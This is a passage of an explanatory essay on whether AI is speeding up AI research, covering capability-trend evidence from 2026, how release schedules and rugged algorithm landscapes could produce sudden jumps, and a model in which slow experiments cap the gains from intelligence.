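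If AI had already greatly accelerated AI research, we would expect capability to be rising faster than its earlier trend. In September 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index was still close to that trend. This is evidence against a large acceleration so far, but only weak evidence about the summer's increase in automation, because a model released in September contains ideas that researchers worked on months earlier. Spending on computers and staff was also growing quickly, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the progress came from AI's own work.

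### Where a sudden step could come from

A long generation time could turn smooth acceleration into visible steps. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and the level of software goes from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. The last step is four doublings, and the step before it is two. At the previous pace, the last step would have taken six months instead of three, so by AI Impacts' measure it is a jump of only three months. But people outside the company would go straight from one model to another with software 16 times as good. Ord warns that larger steps between releases would give society no chance to learn from the harm that models in between might have done.

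The landscape of possible algorithms could also produce jumps. In one toy simulation, each point on a landscape represented a search algorithm, and the point's height showed how well that algorithm searched. Each step replaced the current algorithm with the best one in the region around it, and better algorithms could search larger regions. Outside growth, such as faster computers, also raised the current algorithm's ability by 0.1% per step.

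The algorithm could stay on one hill for a long time while the region it could search slowly expanded. Once that region included a much higher peak, the algorithm moved there, and the region immediately expanded again. Such jumps occurred in 9 of 14 landscapes, and one made the algorithm about 16 times as capable. Natural selection gets trapped on the same kind of rugged landscape, but a more capable algorithm can search further across the valleys.

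The simulation's author later said they no longer endorsed it very much. They had run it only once for each type of landscape and generated the landscapes with a method designed for drawing mountains. That method makes most points about average, whereas the author thinks most possible algorithms are useless and a few are excellent. A grid of points is also a poor substitute for the space of all programs. So the simulation shows that a search for better searchers can jump, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a jump is in real AI research.

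The simulated algorithm also had the unrealistic advantage of being able to examine its whole region in a single step, however large the region was. Real researchers have to test their ideas, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that the time testing takes limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery.

In Luuk's model, a researcher repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability β, which represents intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available. Otherwise the choice is random, and a share f of the hypotheses would lead to progress. The chance of a useful choice is therefore

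β + (1 − β)f

If half the hypotheses are useful, a researcher with β = 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1, because even random choices often work. If almost none are useful, the ratio approaches 9 but can't exceed it. Each test takes the same time whoever chooses it. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

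The limit of 9 follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. Since a probability can't be more than 1, no researcher in the model can be more than ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. A cleverer researcher might also think of hypotheses that weren't on the list, invent a quicker test or learn more from each result, but the model allows none of these. The point about slow tests doesn't depend on that definition, and it is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone could produce new drugs or materials within days.

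Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, but its tests vary widely in length. A researcher can check in seconds whether a short program runs faster, but may have to wait months to learn whether a new training method works on a full-sized model.
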